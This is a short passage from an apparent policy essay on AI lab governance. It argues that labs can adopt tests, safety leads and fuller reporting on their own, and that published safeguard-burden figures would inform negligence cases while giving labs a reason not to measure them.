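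Labs can introduce tests, safety leads and fuller reporting without a new law or a deal with rivals. Reporting should probably come first because it would also support outside remedies. For example, a court deciding whether a lab was negligent may want to know how much of a burden the missing safeguard would have been. But that also gives a lab a reason not to measure the burden, because a published figure as low as 0.2% would make skipping the safeguard much harder to defend.
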